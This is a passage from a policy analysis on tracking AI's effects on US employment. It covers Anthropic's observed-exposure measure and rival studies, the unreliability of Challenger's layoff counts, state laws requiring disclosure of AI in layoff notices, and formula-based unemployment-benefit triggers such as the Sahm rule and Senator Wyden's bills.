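Actual use is still far below what is possible. In computer and mathematical jobs, observed exposure is 33%, while the theoretical score is 94%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry workers score 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, score zero because their tasks rarely or never appear in the records of Claude's use.

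The method involves many judgement calls, such as how much use is enough and how far to discount collaborative use. Massenkoff and McCrory tried many alternatives and found that the ranking of occupations hardly changed. But the scores can change, so a trigger set at a particular score would depend on these judgement calls. For example, if collaborative use counted in full, the clerk would score 50% instead of 40%.

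As a check, Massenkoff and McCrory compared the scores with official employment projections for 2024 to 2034. For every 10 points of observed exposure, projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower. The scores of Eloundou and colleagues showed no such relationship on their own. However, they note that past official projections added little predictive value beyond extending existing trends, so agreement with the projections is weak evidence that observed exposure can predict job losses.

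### The first results

The main test uses the Current Population Survey (CPS) to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% whose exposure score is zero. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment has risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference is indistinguishable from zero. Massenkoff and McCrory also found no clear effect when they defined the exposed group differently, from the top half to the top 5%, or when they looked separately at young workers and at unemployment insurance claims.

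Just before ChatGPT's release, the exposed workers earned 47% more on average than the comparison group and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. The two groups' unemployment rates might therefore have diverged even without AI.

Because unemployment misses many young people who never get a first job, Massenkoff and McCrory also measured what share of people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. The share held steady at about 2% in the unexposed occupations but fell by about half a percentage point in the most exposed ones, where it averaged 14% below its 2022 level over the period since ChatGPT's release. The fall was barely statistically significant, and workers over 25 showed no similar decline. According to TechInformed, the chart of these results originally had the labels for the two groups reversed, and Anthropic corrected it three days after publication.

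The young people missing from these jobs may have stayed with their current employers, found other work or gone back to school. Surveys also measure job changes less reliably than they measure employment. The 14% fall would not justify an alarm on its own, but it deserves more weight because the Stanford economists found a similar slowdown in hiring in payroll records.

### Newer studies disagree

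McCrory updated the analysis in July 2026 and still found no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Publishing a finding at odds with this warning suggests that McCrory has some independence, but Anthropic sells AI and so also benefits from evidence that it has done little harm.

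In November, by contrast, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations, especially among young workers. They were not losing jobs any faster than other workers, but they were taking longer to find new ones.

Suppose, for example, that 1% of workers lose their jobs each month and 30% of unemployed people find one. Unemployment settles at 1 ÷ 31, or about 3.2%. If the share of unemployed people who find a job each month falls to 25%, unemployment rises to 1 ÷ 26, or about 3.8%, even though layoffs have not increased.

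Two studies from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond support part of Kaymak's account. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, found that the chances of finding work had fallen more for unemployed people from highly exposed occupations. But in *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), they calculated that less exposed workers accounted for about half of the overall decline since mid-2023. They concluded that AI exposure was important but not the dominant factor.

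Kaymak and Anthropic may disagree because they measure exposure differently. Kaymak ranks occupations by what AI can do, while Anthropic ranks them by how people use it. If employers hold off on hiring for work they expect AI to do soon, Kaymak's measure would pick this up earlier. But it would also pick up anything else that has slowed hiring in office jobs, such as higher interest rates.

The evidence on recent graduates is mixed too. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. This held even when the count included people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. By contrast, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that among graduates with the most exposed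 majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors. These graduates are employed, so their lost earnings would not show up in Anthropic's main test.

Wage growth may also be slowing for workers who keep their jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) used Anthropic's usage data and found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was largest among the lowest-paid workers. The study comes from Apollo, an investment firm, and its findings need confirmation.

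Anthropic has also studied its own workforce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring. By August, its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. One AI company is a poor guide to the rest of the economy, but it could show what happens first at employers that adopt AI heavily.

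### How many people the test could miss

Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their test could detect a rise of about 1 percentage point in unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers, relative to the unexposed group. They call this a ballpark figure.

In November 2026, 6.9 million Americans were unemployed, or 4.0% of the labor force, according to Money Tracker Daily. This implies a labor force of about 172 million people, about 166 million of them with jobs. A quarter of the labor force is 43 million people, and 1 percentage point of that group is about 430,000.

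The table compares this with a smaller change and with Anthropic's two scenarios. In the first scenario, exposed workers go through the equivalent of the 2007–09 recession and their unemployment doubles. In the second, employers lay off everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce.

| Unemployment in the most exposed quarter | Additional people out of work | National unemployment rate | Would the test detect it? |
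|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 3% to 3.5% | 215,000 | About 4.1% | Probably not |
| Rises from 3% to 4% | 430,000 | About 4.3% | Just about |
| Doubles from 3% to 6% | 1.3 million | About 4.8% | Yes |
| Rises from 3% to 43% | About 17 million | About 13% | Yes, but nobody would need it |

The tracker is most useful for changes like the third one. A national rate of 4.8% would not look alarming, and without a breakdown by exposure, officials might not notice a recession confined to office workers.

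The number of people who lose their jobs in a year can be much higher than the number unemployed at any one time. If each person takes six months to find work, 430,000 people unemployed at any one time would mean about 860,000 losing their jobs each year. If 45% of unemployed people find work or stop looking each month, the figure would be about 2.3 million a year. The 45% rate comes from *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026). It probably describes displaced office workers less well, because it is an average that includes people who were only briefly out of work.

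The test could also miss a sudden shock for a time, because the main estimate averages the whole period since ChatGPT's release. If the gap between the two groups stayed flat for 44 months and then jumped by 6 percentage points for four months, the 48-month average would rise by only half a point, even with 2.6 million more people out of work. The monthly chart would show the jump, so an alarm should use a recent period, such as the last six months, although the estimate would be noisier.

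Meng and Chen repeated the unemployment test with data through January 2026 and found that the gap had widened by 0.21 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.58). The top of that range is equivalent to about 250,000 people, fewer than Anthropic's rough figure. When they ran the test on November 2015 to January 2019, well before ChatGPT, the gap had widened by 0.31 points, so the recent change is not unusual.

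None of these figures include jobs that employers never offered. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimates that the US economy has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–19 trend would predict. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring, not layoffs, and says that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The estimate depends heavily on whether the old trend would have continued. But if AI caused even a third of the shortfall, that would be 500,000 jobs, and many of the people who would have held them might be working elsewhere or no longer looking.

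### The Yale Budget Lab's comparison

The Budget Lab, a policy research center at Yale, has a broader tracker that measures how quickly the mix of occupations is changing and how long people from exposed jobs stay unemployed. The mix has changed since ChatGPT's release, but not fast enough to suggest a major disruption. According to Fortune (2026), the Budget Lab said the picture "largely reflects stability".

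Researchers who track the mix of occupations don't have to decide in advance which ones AI will affect. But if AI reduced employment by 5% in every occupation, the mix would not change. It also would not change if firms replaced junior accountants with fewer senior ones while other occupations shrank at the same rate.

A follow-up study compared employment in more and less exposed occupations. To adjust for underlying differences between them, it gave more weight to the less exposed occupations that best matched the more exposed ones. This is better than comparing dissimilar occupations, such as programmers and cooks. The study also found no evidence of an effect, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). An October update again found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

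Meng and Chen re-estimated a simpler version of the Budget Lab's comparison with CPS data from early 2022 to early 2026. Employment in the exposed occupations grew about 1.3% more than in the others. But the confidence interval ran from a 5% relative fall to an 8% relative rise, so the comparison is consistent with substantial losses, substantial gains or no effect.

### Could all the time saved have become lost jobs?

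Meng and Chen judged whether a 5% fall would be large by comparing it with how much work AI does. In surveys between late 2024 and mid-2026, US workers aged 18 to 64 reported spending 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and said it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Employers might use the time saved to produce more, or they might need fewer people. Meng and Chen asked whether the null results rule out the extreme case, in which employers cut jobs in proportion to all the time saved.

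Their equation for each occupation is:

change in log employment = −q × D × u

- u is the occupation's observed exposure.
- D converts exposure into time, so D × u is the share of the occupation's working hours that people spend using AI.
- q is how much employment falls for each unit of time spent using AI.

For the dates of the Budget Lab comparison, each hour spent using AI saved about 0.36 hours, or 22 minutes. If employers turned all of that time into job cuts, q would be 0.36, which is the benchmark. Meng and Chen found that the largest value of q consistent with the employment data was 0.39. Because 0.39 is higher than 0.36, the data do not rule out that all the time saved became lost jobs.

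In this comparison D is 0.46, so the insurance clerk with an observed exposure of 40% would spend about 18% of working time using AI (0.46 × 0.40). Employment of such clerks would fall by about 6.4% at the benchmark and about 6.9% at the upper bound. Across the exposed occupations as a group, the benchmark implies a relative fall of about 4.6%, which is just inside the confidence interval's limit of 5%.

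If job losses eliminated 2.2% of all working hours, the United States would lose about 3.6 million jobs at today's level of employment. This figure is hypothetical. The Budget Lab comparison's best estimate is a slight relative gain for exposed occupations, and its data are fully consistent with no job losses.

The bound depends on several assumptions:

- An hour of AI use has the same proportional effect on jobs in every occupation.
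- Time spent using AI rises in proportion to observed exposure.
- AI does not affect employment in the less exposed occupations, for example by pushing displaced workers into them.
- Without AI, employment in both groups would have followed the same trend.
- The workers surveyed about their use of AI are comparable to those in the employment data.

The assumption about time matters most here, because 0.39 and 0.36 are so close. If AI hours rose over 10% more steeply with exposure than Meng and Chen assume, the same data would exclude the benchmark. But their rough comparison of 22 occupation groups suggests that hours rise much less steeply, in which case the null result would exclude even less. The groups are too broad to settle the question, so Meng and Chen want trackers to publish AI hours for individual occupations.

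Displaced workers who move into less exposed jobs would shift the result in the opposite direction. They count twice in the comparison, so the true loss could be smaller than the bound implies.

The result also depends on technical choices, some of which Meng and Chen made after seeing their findings. In an earlier analysis, a version that removed the 2015–19 trend appeared to exclude the benchmark, but it no longer did when they increased the number of simulated samples from 499 to almost two million. Their re-estimate of another study, by Bharat Chandar of the Stanford team, gives a clearer result, with a bound of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35.

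The benchmark also understates the worst case. It covers time saved by people who use AI in their jobs, but an automated phone agent can replace a worker without any employee using it. Brookings reported that 77% of the tasks businesses gave Claude through its programming interface were automation. Employers who expect AI to improve could also cut more jobs than today's time savings justify.

With every null result, a tracker should therefore report the largest job loss that its data cannot rule out. An official who reads only "no significant effect" may conclude that nothing is wrong. If the report also said "anything from a 5% fall to an 8% rise", the official would know that the question was still unsettled and might approve inexpensive preparations.

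### The limits of one company's data

Observed exposure depends on who uses Claude as well as on what AI can do. Claude is especially popular for programming, which probably helps explain why programmers have the highest score. If accountants mostly use a rival model, their score will be too low. And if a large customer switched from Claude to a competitor, observed exposure would fall even though AI was doing just as much work.

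The choice of exposure measure may matter more in future than it has so far. EIG (2025) tested five measures from four research papers and found similar results with each. But *Who Uses AI?* found that changing the platform behind the measure changed the estimated effect. Different measures can easily give similar results when there is little effect to find, yet point to different groups of workers once job losses begin.

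The measure also ignores any task that Eloundou and colleagues rated in early 2023 as beyond language models, however much people now use Claude for it. Such tasks made up only 3% of Claude's use in the records behind the March report, so the omission made little difference. As AI improves, though, the omission will hide the new abilities that an early warning system should detect. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest updating the ratings. Until then, a tracker could at least report the share of Claude's use that goes to the excluded tasks.

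Anthropic publishes its scores for tasks and occupations, so other economists can repeat the employment tests, as Edlich and Slok did with its usage data, but they cannot check the underlying conversations. Anthropic said it would revisit the analysis periodically but has not committed to a schedule. McCrory announced the July update in an essay on X. If the results turned bad and no update appeared, outsiders would find it hard to tell that from an ordinary gap between reports.

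## Counting layoffs blamed on AI, and laws that require disclosure

Economists must infer from surveys and payroll records whether AI caused a job loss. Employers are in a better position to know, and some publicly name AI as a reason for layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that companies hire to help laid-off staff find new work, counts these statements each month, and much of the news coverage of AI layoffs relies on its count.

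US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026 and attributed 20,992 of them, or 28%, to AI, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The AI figure was more than sixteen times October's 1,265. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI from January through November, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025.

### What Challenger counts

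CME Group (2026) describes the Challenger report as a count of layoff announcements based on mass-layoff data from state labor departments. Challenger sorts the cuts by industry, state and the employer's stated reason, such as market conditions, a closing or AI, but does not verify the reasons.

Not every announced job cut results in someone losing their job. According to CME Group (2025), employers may be dismissing staff, removing open positions or withdrawing earlier hiring plans. They may make the cuts immediately, years later or never.

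Procter & Gamble announced in November that by 2030 it would employ 20% to 30% fewer people in product supply, and gave AI as one reason. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put that month's cuts at consumer products companies at 16,807, the most since at least 2012. Cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790, which suggests that one company's plan made up much of the November total. If a company spreads 15,000 cuts evenly over four years, it cuts about 310 jobs a month, but Challenger counts all 15,000 in the first month.

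The AI count also depends on how Challenger labels the reasons for job cuts. In 2025 it had a separate category for "technological updates", which Tech.co's *7,000 Jobs Lost Last Month Were ‘Specifically’ Due to AI* (2025) said probably included AI. By September, Challenger had attributed 20,219 cuts to technological updates and 17,375 to AI, so merging the two categories would have more than doubled the AI count.

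Even the largest of these numbers is small compared with all US layoffs. Employers announced 43,281 cuts in September 2026. In the last full week of that month, Americans filed 197,000 new claims for unemployment benefits, according to *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低* (李, 2026). That rate would produce about 850,000 claims a month, roughly twenty times the announced cuts. If every cut that employers blamed on AI in November had led to a claim that month, those cuts would have accounted for about one in forty claims. Their share of all layoffs would be smaller still, because many people who lose their jobs never file for benefits.

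### An alarm based on the 2026 figures

The table combines figures from Blumenfeld, Human Resources Director, CME Group, IANS's *AI becomes top cause of US job cuts in 2026* (2026), and CBS News' *U.S. layoffs in 2026 are down nearly 40% from last year* (2026). The AI counts for January to March come from rounded percentages, and the figures for the paired months come from running totals.

| 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI share |
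|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | About 7,600 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | About 4,800 | 10% |
| March | 60,620 | About 15,200 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June and July together | 79,278 | 24,999 | 32% |
| August and September together | 96,162 | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

If a state had set an alarm for any month in which employers blamed AI for more than 10,000 cuts, it would have gone off in early April, on the March figures, because Challenger usually publishes within days of the month's end. It would have gone off again for April, May and at least one of June and July, stopped for three months, and restarted in December, on the November figures. With a threshold of 21,000, it would have gone off only for April and May, and November would have fallen short by eight cuts.

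The series was just as erratic in 2025. Employers blamed AI for 31,039 cuts in October, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025). The running totals imply about 6,300 in November and only 142 in December. AI's real effect on employment could hardly have changed that fast. The swings mostly reflect when a few large companies made announcements.

A three-month average would be steadier. It would have passed 10,000 in April, a month later than the monthly count, and stayed above it through July. By September it would have fallen below 10,000, and the November jump would not have pushed it back over. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether November began a longer rise or only reflected layoffs at Procter & Gamble, which nobody could tell from the count.

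It is also hard to say whether the spring alarms would have been false. CBS News' *Job cuts plunge to a 2-year low despite AI fears, economic shocks* (2026) reported that announced cuts fell to a two-year low in July. New benefit claims in late September were close to their lowest since 1969, and no wave of layoffs had followed the alarms. But the AI cuts were too few to show up clearly in national claims, and some employers may not have carried them out yet. Without a way to check whether past alarms were right, officials could not learn whether to trust new ones.

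Earlier in the year, the employers that blamed AI for layoffs had mostly been technology companies, but in November they included consumer products makers and insurers. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, more than in any other month on record, including November 2008, during the financial crisis. Allstate, one of the largest insurers, named AI as a factor. A tracker could therefore count the employers that blame AI and the industries they belong to, as well as the jobs they attribute to it. A single company with a very large layoff plan would then add only one to the count of employers.

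### Why the stated reasons are unreliable

A company with falling sales has a reason to attribute its layoffs to AI, because investors would rather hear about efficiency than about weak demand. Elena Magrini, an economist at the data firm Lightcast, said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that AI "replacing" workers en masse was not visible in the labor data, which gives some support to the suspicion that companies overstate AI's role. However, Anthropic's estimate of its own tracker's sensitivity implies that the same data could miss a few hundred thousand lost jobs.

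Sceptics also argue that few companies could have replaced staff with AI, because most could not get it to work. The Office of Rep. Foushee (2025), in a report on AI and jobs, cited an MIT finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots failed. This argument was reasonable in 2025, but it is much weaker for layoffs in late 2026, after more than a year of rapid improvement in AI.

Some companies that blame layoffs on AI may be telling the truth even if AI has not replaced any of their workers. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said of the April cuts that the money for the roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was taking over the jobs, according to CME Group (2026). A company that dismisses 500 people to pay for data centers has cut jobs because of AI, but AI is not doing their work. Those losses fall outside the definition of AI displacement, though the people affected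 need the same help. The losses could also end sooner than displacement would, since the company may hire again when its spending on AI slows.

Other employers have reasons to hide AI's role, since customers, unions and remaining staff may react badly to the news that software has replaced people. Fear of bad publicity already affects when companies announce layoffs. According to Axios' *October layoffs hit 22-year high as labor market wobbles, Challenger says* (2025), large cuts late in the year became less common as social media made it easier to shame companies for firing people before the holidays. The same fear probably affects the reasons companies give for layoffs.

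The two kinds of error do not reliably cancel out. Suppose employers cut 50,000 jobs a month, 10,000 of them because of AI. They hide half of those 10,000 and falsely blame AI for a quarter of the other 40,000. The published count is 5,000 + 10,000 = 15,000, which is 50% too high. Then investors lose interest in AI, and employers falsely blame it for only 2% of the other cuts. The count drops to 5,000 + 800 = 5,800, so a trigger set at 10,000 would switch off even though AI is still replacing 10,000 workers a month.

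### The disclosure laws

One remedy is to make employers state the reason for layoffs in an official document. Most of the new laws do this through WARN notices, named after the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988. The act generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice before closing a site or laying off 50 or more people there. Some states have stricter versions, such as New York's, which covers employers with 50 or more workers and requires 90 days' notice.

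The table summarizes the main measures, based on *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) and *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (New York State Senate, 2026).

| Measure | Who reports | What they report | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's WARN checkbox | Employers filing WARN notices | Whether the layoffs are related to AI | With each notice | In use since 2025 |
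| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Employers filing WARN notices | Whether the layoffs are connected to AI or other new technology | With each notice | In force since October 2026 |
| California's SB 951 | Employers making mass layoffs, relocations or terminations | Whether AI is responsible | In a notice to employees, with a statewide summary every quarter | Signed in September 2026, takes effect in July 2027 |
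| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Public companies, and businesses with more than 50 employees, that do business in the state | Jobs and hours lost or gained because of AI, and positions left unfilled | Every year | Passed by the legislature, but still unsigned on 27 August 2026 |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Companies and federal agencies | Layoffs related to AI | To the Labor Department, for a public report | In Congress, with a House version introduced in June 2026 |

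The PREPARE Act, another bill in Congress, would likewise make employers disclose AI's role in mass layoffs.

New York has the longest record to check, but Giella reported in December 2026 that no WARN notice there had cited AI. A count of zero is hard to believe when employers across the country publicly blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in eleven months. If only 2% of those cuts were in New York, that would be about 2,800 jobs. Some of those layoffs would have been too small to require a notice, but probably not all.

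The difference may arise because a chief executive talking to investors can credit AI without having to prove it, while a company lawyer filling in a government form has good reason to avoid an unnecessary admission. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, blamed the lack of guidance about what counts and whether employers must answer. Without it, he said, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". An employer that has reorganized a department, moved some of its work abroad and given the rest to AI could honestly tick the box or leave it blank.

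Penalties do little to solve this. Under the federal WARN Act, an employer that fails to give notice can owe its workers up to 60 days' pay and benefits. That gives employers a strong incentive to file on time, but not to state the true reason for the layoffs. Neither Giella's account of the state laws nor the New York State Senate's summary of its bill mentions a penalty for a false answer about AI. Even a large fine would be hard to enforce while the question is about an employer's motives.

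Legislators could get better answers by having layoff notices ask for facts, such as the occupations affected, the tasks those workers did, and whether software, contractors, an overseas office or nobody will do those tasks now. An official could check the answers a year later, for example by seeing whether an employer that claimed AI had taken over its customer service is advertising for call-centre staff. Checking one notice in twenty at random would give employers a reason to be careful. States could also publish only totals by occupation and county, which would reduce employers' fear of public shaming but prevent journalists and researchers from checking individual companies' claims.

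Connecticut's law is too new to judge. California's law will be a larger test because employers there account for 20% of the job cuts announced nationally in 2026. California's law also requires the state's Employment Development Department to study AI's effect on hiring, which WARN notices do not cover.

### What advance notice adds

A WARN notice arrives about two months before people lose their jobs, whereas people file unemployment claims afterwards. WFP's phone calls and cash payments in Bangladesh took ten days, so two months would be plenty for a similar response. It is also enough time for a state to send advisers to a workplace, register people for benefits and match them with local vacancies. It is too short to design and fund a retraining programme, so the state would need to have one ready.

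California's quarterly summary would use up this lead time. If an employer gives 60 days' notice on 1 July 2027, the jobs end on 30 August. The state cannot publish its July to September summary before October, at least a month after the layoffs, so legislators who relied on it would get no advance warning, even though the workers would. The state could fix this cheaply by publishing a running total every week.

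Challenger's count can give much more warning than WARN notices. Procter & Gamble, for example, announced its target about four years before the deadline. But such plans are vague about who will lose their jobs and when, and companies often change them. Officials could contact a company when it announces a plan, then use its WARN notice to decide when to send help.

Large employers can also cut many jobs without filing a notice. A company that lays off ten people a month at one site would cut 120 jobs in a year without reaching the usual federal threshold, which generally combines layoffs over 90 days. It could also stop replacing people who leave. If 7% of its staff retire or resign each year, its workforce will be about 25% smaller after four years without any layoffs (0.93⁴ ≈ 0.75), which is in the middle of Procter & Gamble's target range.

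WARN laws protect existing employees, so layoff notices don't record jobs that employers never offered. The decline in employment among young workers in exposed occupations comes mainly from slower hiring, and the notices would miss most of it even if every employer complied. Challenger also counts announced hiring plans, but these are a poor substitute because about 72% of the hiring that employers announced in 2026 was seasonal, and a few large companies accounted for most of it.

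New York's AI Labor Information Act would do the most to fill this gap, since it would require employers to report positions they chose not to refill because of AI. The House sponsors of the federal Clarity Act also want data on changes in hiring. But the New York reports would be annual, so the state might not learn until 2028 about a position left vacant in January 2027. The New York act would also miss jobs that were never created. If an accounting firm won enough new clients to need 80 more junior staff but used AI instead, it would have nothing to report, because it would not have cut a job or left an existing one vacant.

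Nobody can count those 80 jobs directly, and asking the firm to estimate them would bring back the problem of motives. But the firm could report every quarter how many people it hired in each occupation, and how many were in their first job. If it hired 100 junior accountants in 2026 and 20 in 2027 while its revenue grew, officials would have reason to look closer, whatever the firm said about AI.

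## Unemployment benefits that switch on by formula

Officials who receive a layoff notice do not have to act on it. In one part of labor policy, though, the law already links an indicator to an action. Since 1970, a formula has allowed US states to pay extra weeks of benefits when their unemployment is high enough, much as a river forecast released cash in Bangladesh. The formula has rarely worked well in a recession, mainly because of how Congress wrote it.

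### The Sahm rule

Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the US Federal Reserve, proposed in 2019 that the government send money to households automatically when a recession begins. Congress can take months to agree on such payments, and recessions are hard to recognize while they are happening. The committee that officially dates them did not announce until December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007.

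Sahm's trigger compares recent unemployment with its low point over the past year:

signal = average unemployment rate over the latest three months − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months

The payments would start when the signal reached 0.5 percentage points.

In 2024, for example, the unemployment rate as first published was 4.0% in May, 4.1% in June and 4.3% in July, an average of 4.13%. The lowest three-month average in the previous year was 3.6%. The signal was therefore 0.53 points, just enough to indicate a recession.

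The Sahm rule crossed its threshold in 2024, but no recession followed. In tests on data back to 1970, it had crossed the threshold early in every US recession and at no other time. Unemployment rose in 2024 partly because more people, including recent immigrants, had started looking for work. Sahm said at the time that she did not think a recession had begun.

Sending payments to most households on that signal would have been an expensive mistake. Extra weeks of unemployment benefits would have cost much less, because only people who had used up their ordinary benefits and were still out of work could have claimed them. Under the cost-loss rule, the threshold can be lower when a false alarm costs less, so the half-point test is probably better suited to extending benefits than to the payments Sahm had in mind.

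The rule also depends on how fast unemployment rises. Half a percentage point of today's labor force is about 860,000 people. The rule would trigger if AI put that many out of work within six months, but not if the same rise took two years, because the low point of the previous 12 months would be rising too.

### Why Extended Benefits fire late

Most states pay ordinary unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12. A joint federal and state programme, Extended Benefits, adds 13 to 20 weeks in states with high unemployment. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* calls the programme's role in past recessions "exceedingly limited" and blames its triggers. Congress has temporarily expanded benefits nine times, most recently during the pandemic.

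The standard trigger requires the insured unemployment rate, roughly the share of the labor force receiving benefits, to reach 5%. If one in three unemployed people collects benefits, that happens only when total unemployment reaches 15%. Equitable Growth cites a 2022 BLS finding that almost three-quarters of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied. It also reports that claims in 2026 have not risen in step with unemployment. The program therefore has serious basis risk, because its index can stay low while many people are out of work.

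The current rules have other defects, which Senator Bennet's office's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) proposes to remove:

- The insured rate leaves out people who have moved on to extended benefits. It can therefore fall during a long recession even if nobody finds work.
- The rate must also be at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. A state stuck at 5.5% would stop qualifying by the third year.
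- After the extra weeks end in a state, they cannot restart for 13 weeks.
- States normally pay half the cost.

States may also adopt a trigger that uses the total unemployment rate and starts at 6.5%, but many have not. They have a reason to avoid it because they share the cost of the benefits.

The 20% test guards against setting a threshold that some places always exceed, as happened with malnutrition in Somalia. But a trigger that measures only change cannot detect a crisis that continues after unemployment stops rising. A better rule would start benefits when unemployment rises quickly and stop them only when it has returned to a low level.

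### Senator Wyden's bill

On 23 October 2026, Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026). It would make every state offer at least 26 weeks of ordinary benefits. Benefits would replace 75% of earnings, up to a cap, and the federal government would pay the full cost of extended benefits. Under the bill, benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026).

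That is a high threshold. In the past forty years, US unemployment has passed 8.5% only after the 2008 financial crisis and during the pandemic.

The bill expands an earlier one, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The earlier bill, the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), has a series of triggers, including a half-point test much like Sahm's. The table lists each trigger and the rise in unemployment needed to reach it from the November 2026 rate of 4.0%.

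| Trigger in the 2025 bill (three-month average) | Extra weeks | Additional people unemployed nationally |
|---|---|---|
| National rate 0.5 points above its low of the past year | 13 | 0.9 million |
| State or national rate of 5.5% | 13 | 2.6 million |
| 6.5% | 26 | 4.3 million |
| 7.5% | 39 | 6.0 million |
| 8.5% | 52 | 7.7 million |

The 2025 bill would add another 13 weeks if unemployment has both risen by half a point and reached 5.5%. Its formula averages the latest three months with published data, so a missing month like October 2025 would not stop it from working. BLS would have to state in every monthly jobs report whether the half-point trigger was on.

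CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes the new bill as doubling benefits to 52 weeks. The 2025 bill adds 52 weeks to at least 26 weeks of ordinary benefits, for a total of at least 78 weeks, which is at least half a year more.

These triggers are met only after people have lost their jobs, but extended benefits could still start before ordinary benefits run out. Suppose unemployment jumps from 4% to 7% in March and stays there. The three-month average is 5% in March, 6% in April and 7% in May. The March figures meet the half-point trigger, April's meet the 5.5% trigger and May's meet the 6.5% trigger. Someone laid off in March who gets 26 weeks of ordinary benefits does not need the extension until September. In North Carolina, where benefits run out after 12 weeks, the same person would need it in June, about when officials would be acting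 on the May figures.

The rule for ending the extra weeks is less suited to AI. In the 2025 bill, the half-point trigger switches off when three conditions hold:

- the three-month average has fallen for two months in a row
- it is below 5.5%
- it is less than 1.5 points above its level when the trigger switched on

If AI permanently raised unemployment from 4.0% to 4.8%, a small random dip in the rate could meet all three conditions for ending extended benefits. The trigger would not then restart them, because 4.8% would have become the new low point. People already receiving extended benefits could continue for up to six months, but people laid off later would get none.

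The 2025 bill includes a jobseeker's allowance of $250 a week for 26 weeks, or $6,500 in total, for young people who have not earned enough to qualify for ordinary benefits. The allowance does not depend on a trigger, and it would also cover self-employed people. The 2026 bill has a jobseeker's allowance too, which would help young people whether or not economists could prove that AI had reduced hiring.

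Wyden's new bill is still a draft, and Blake reports that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Finance Committee. If it became law, its standards for ordinary benefits would take effect by January 2028. Earlier versions appeared in a 2021 draft (Senate Finance Committee, 2021) and a 2023 announcement (Senate Finance Committee, 2023), but Congress passed neither version. As with famine warnings, people have understood the problem for years without fixing it.

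### Anthropic's tiers

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework that uses the unemployment rate as its main trigger. The first tier starts at about 5% unemployment and includes training grants, investment accounts that would give people a share in AI's gains, and wage insurance, which temporarily tops up the pay of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs. The second, at about 10%, adds longer unemployment benefits, help for particular industries, and payments to people who have used up their benefits. A third tier covers a world in which work no longer provides most people's income.

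These rates describe scenarios more than legal thresholds. Going from 5% to 10% would mean 8.6 million more people out of work. At 7%, Wyden's 2025 bill would already provide at least 26 extra weeks of benefits, while it is unclear from Anthropic's framework how much of the second tier should have begun. Waiting for 10% would mean waiting until unemployment was as high as its peak after the 2008 financial crisis.

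Anthropic also says it would support government rules to slow displacement once it reaches second-tier levels, provided the rules applied to all firms. An AI company has an obvious interest in setting that threshold high, but in saying this Anthropic accepts that retraining and benefits might not be enough.

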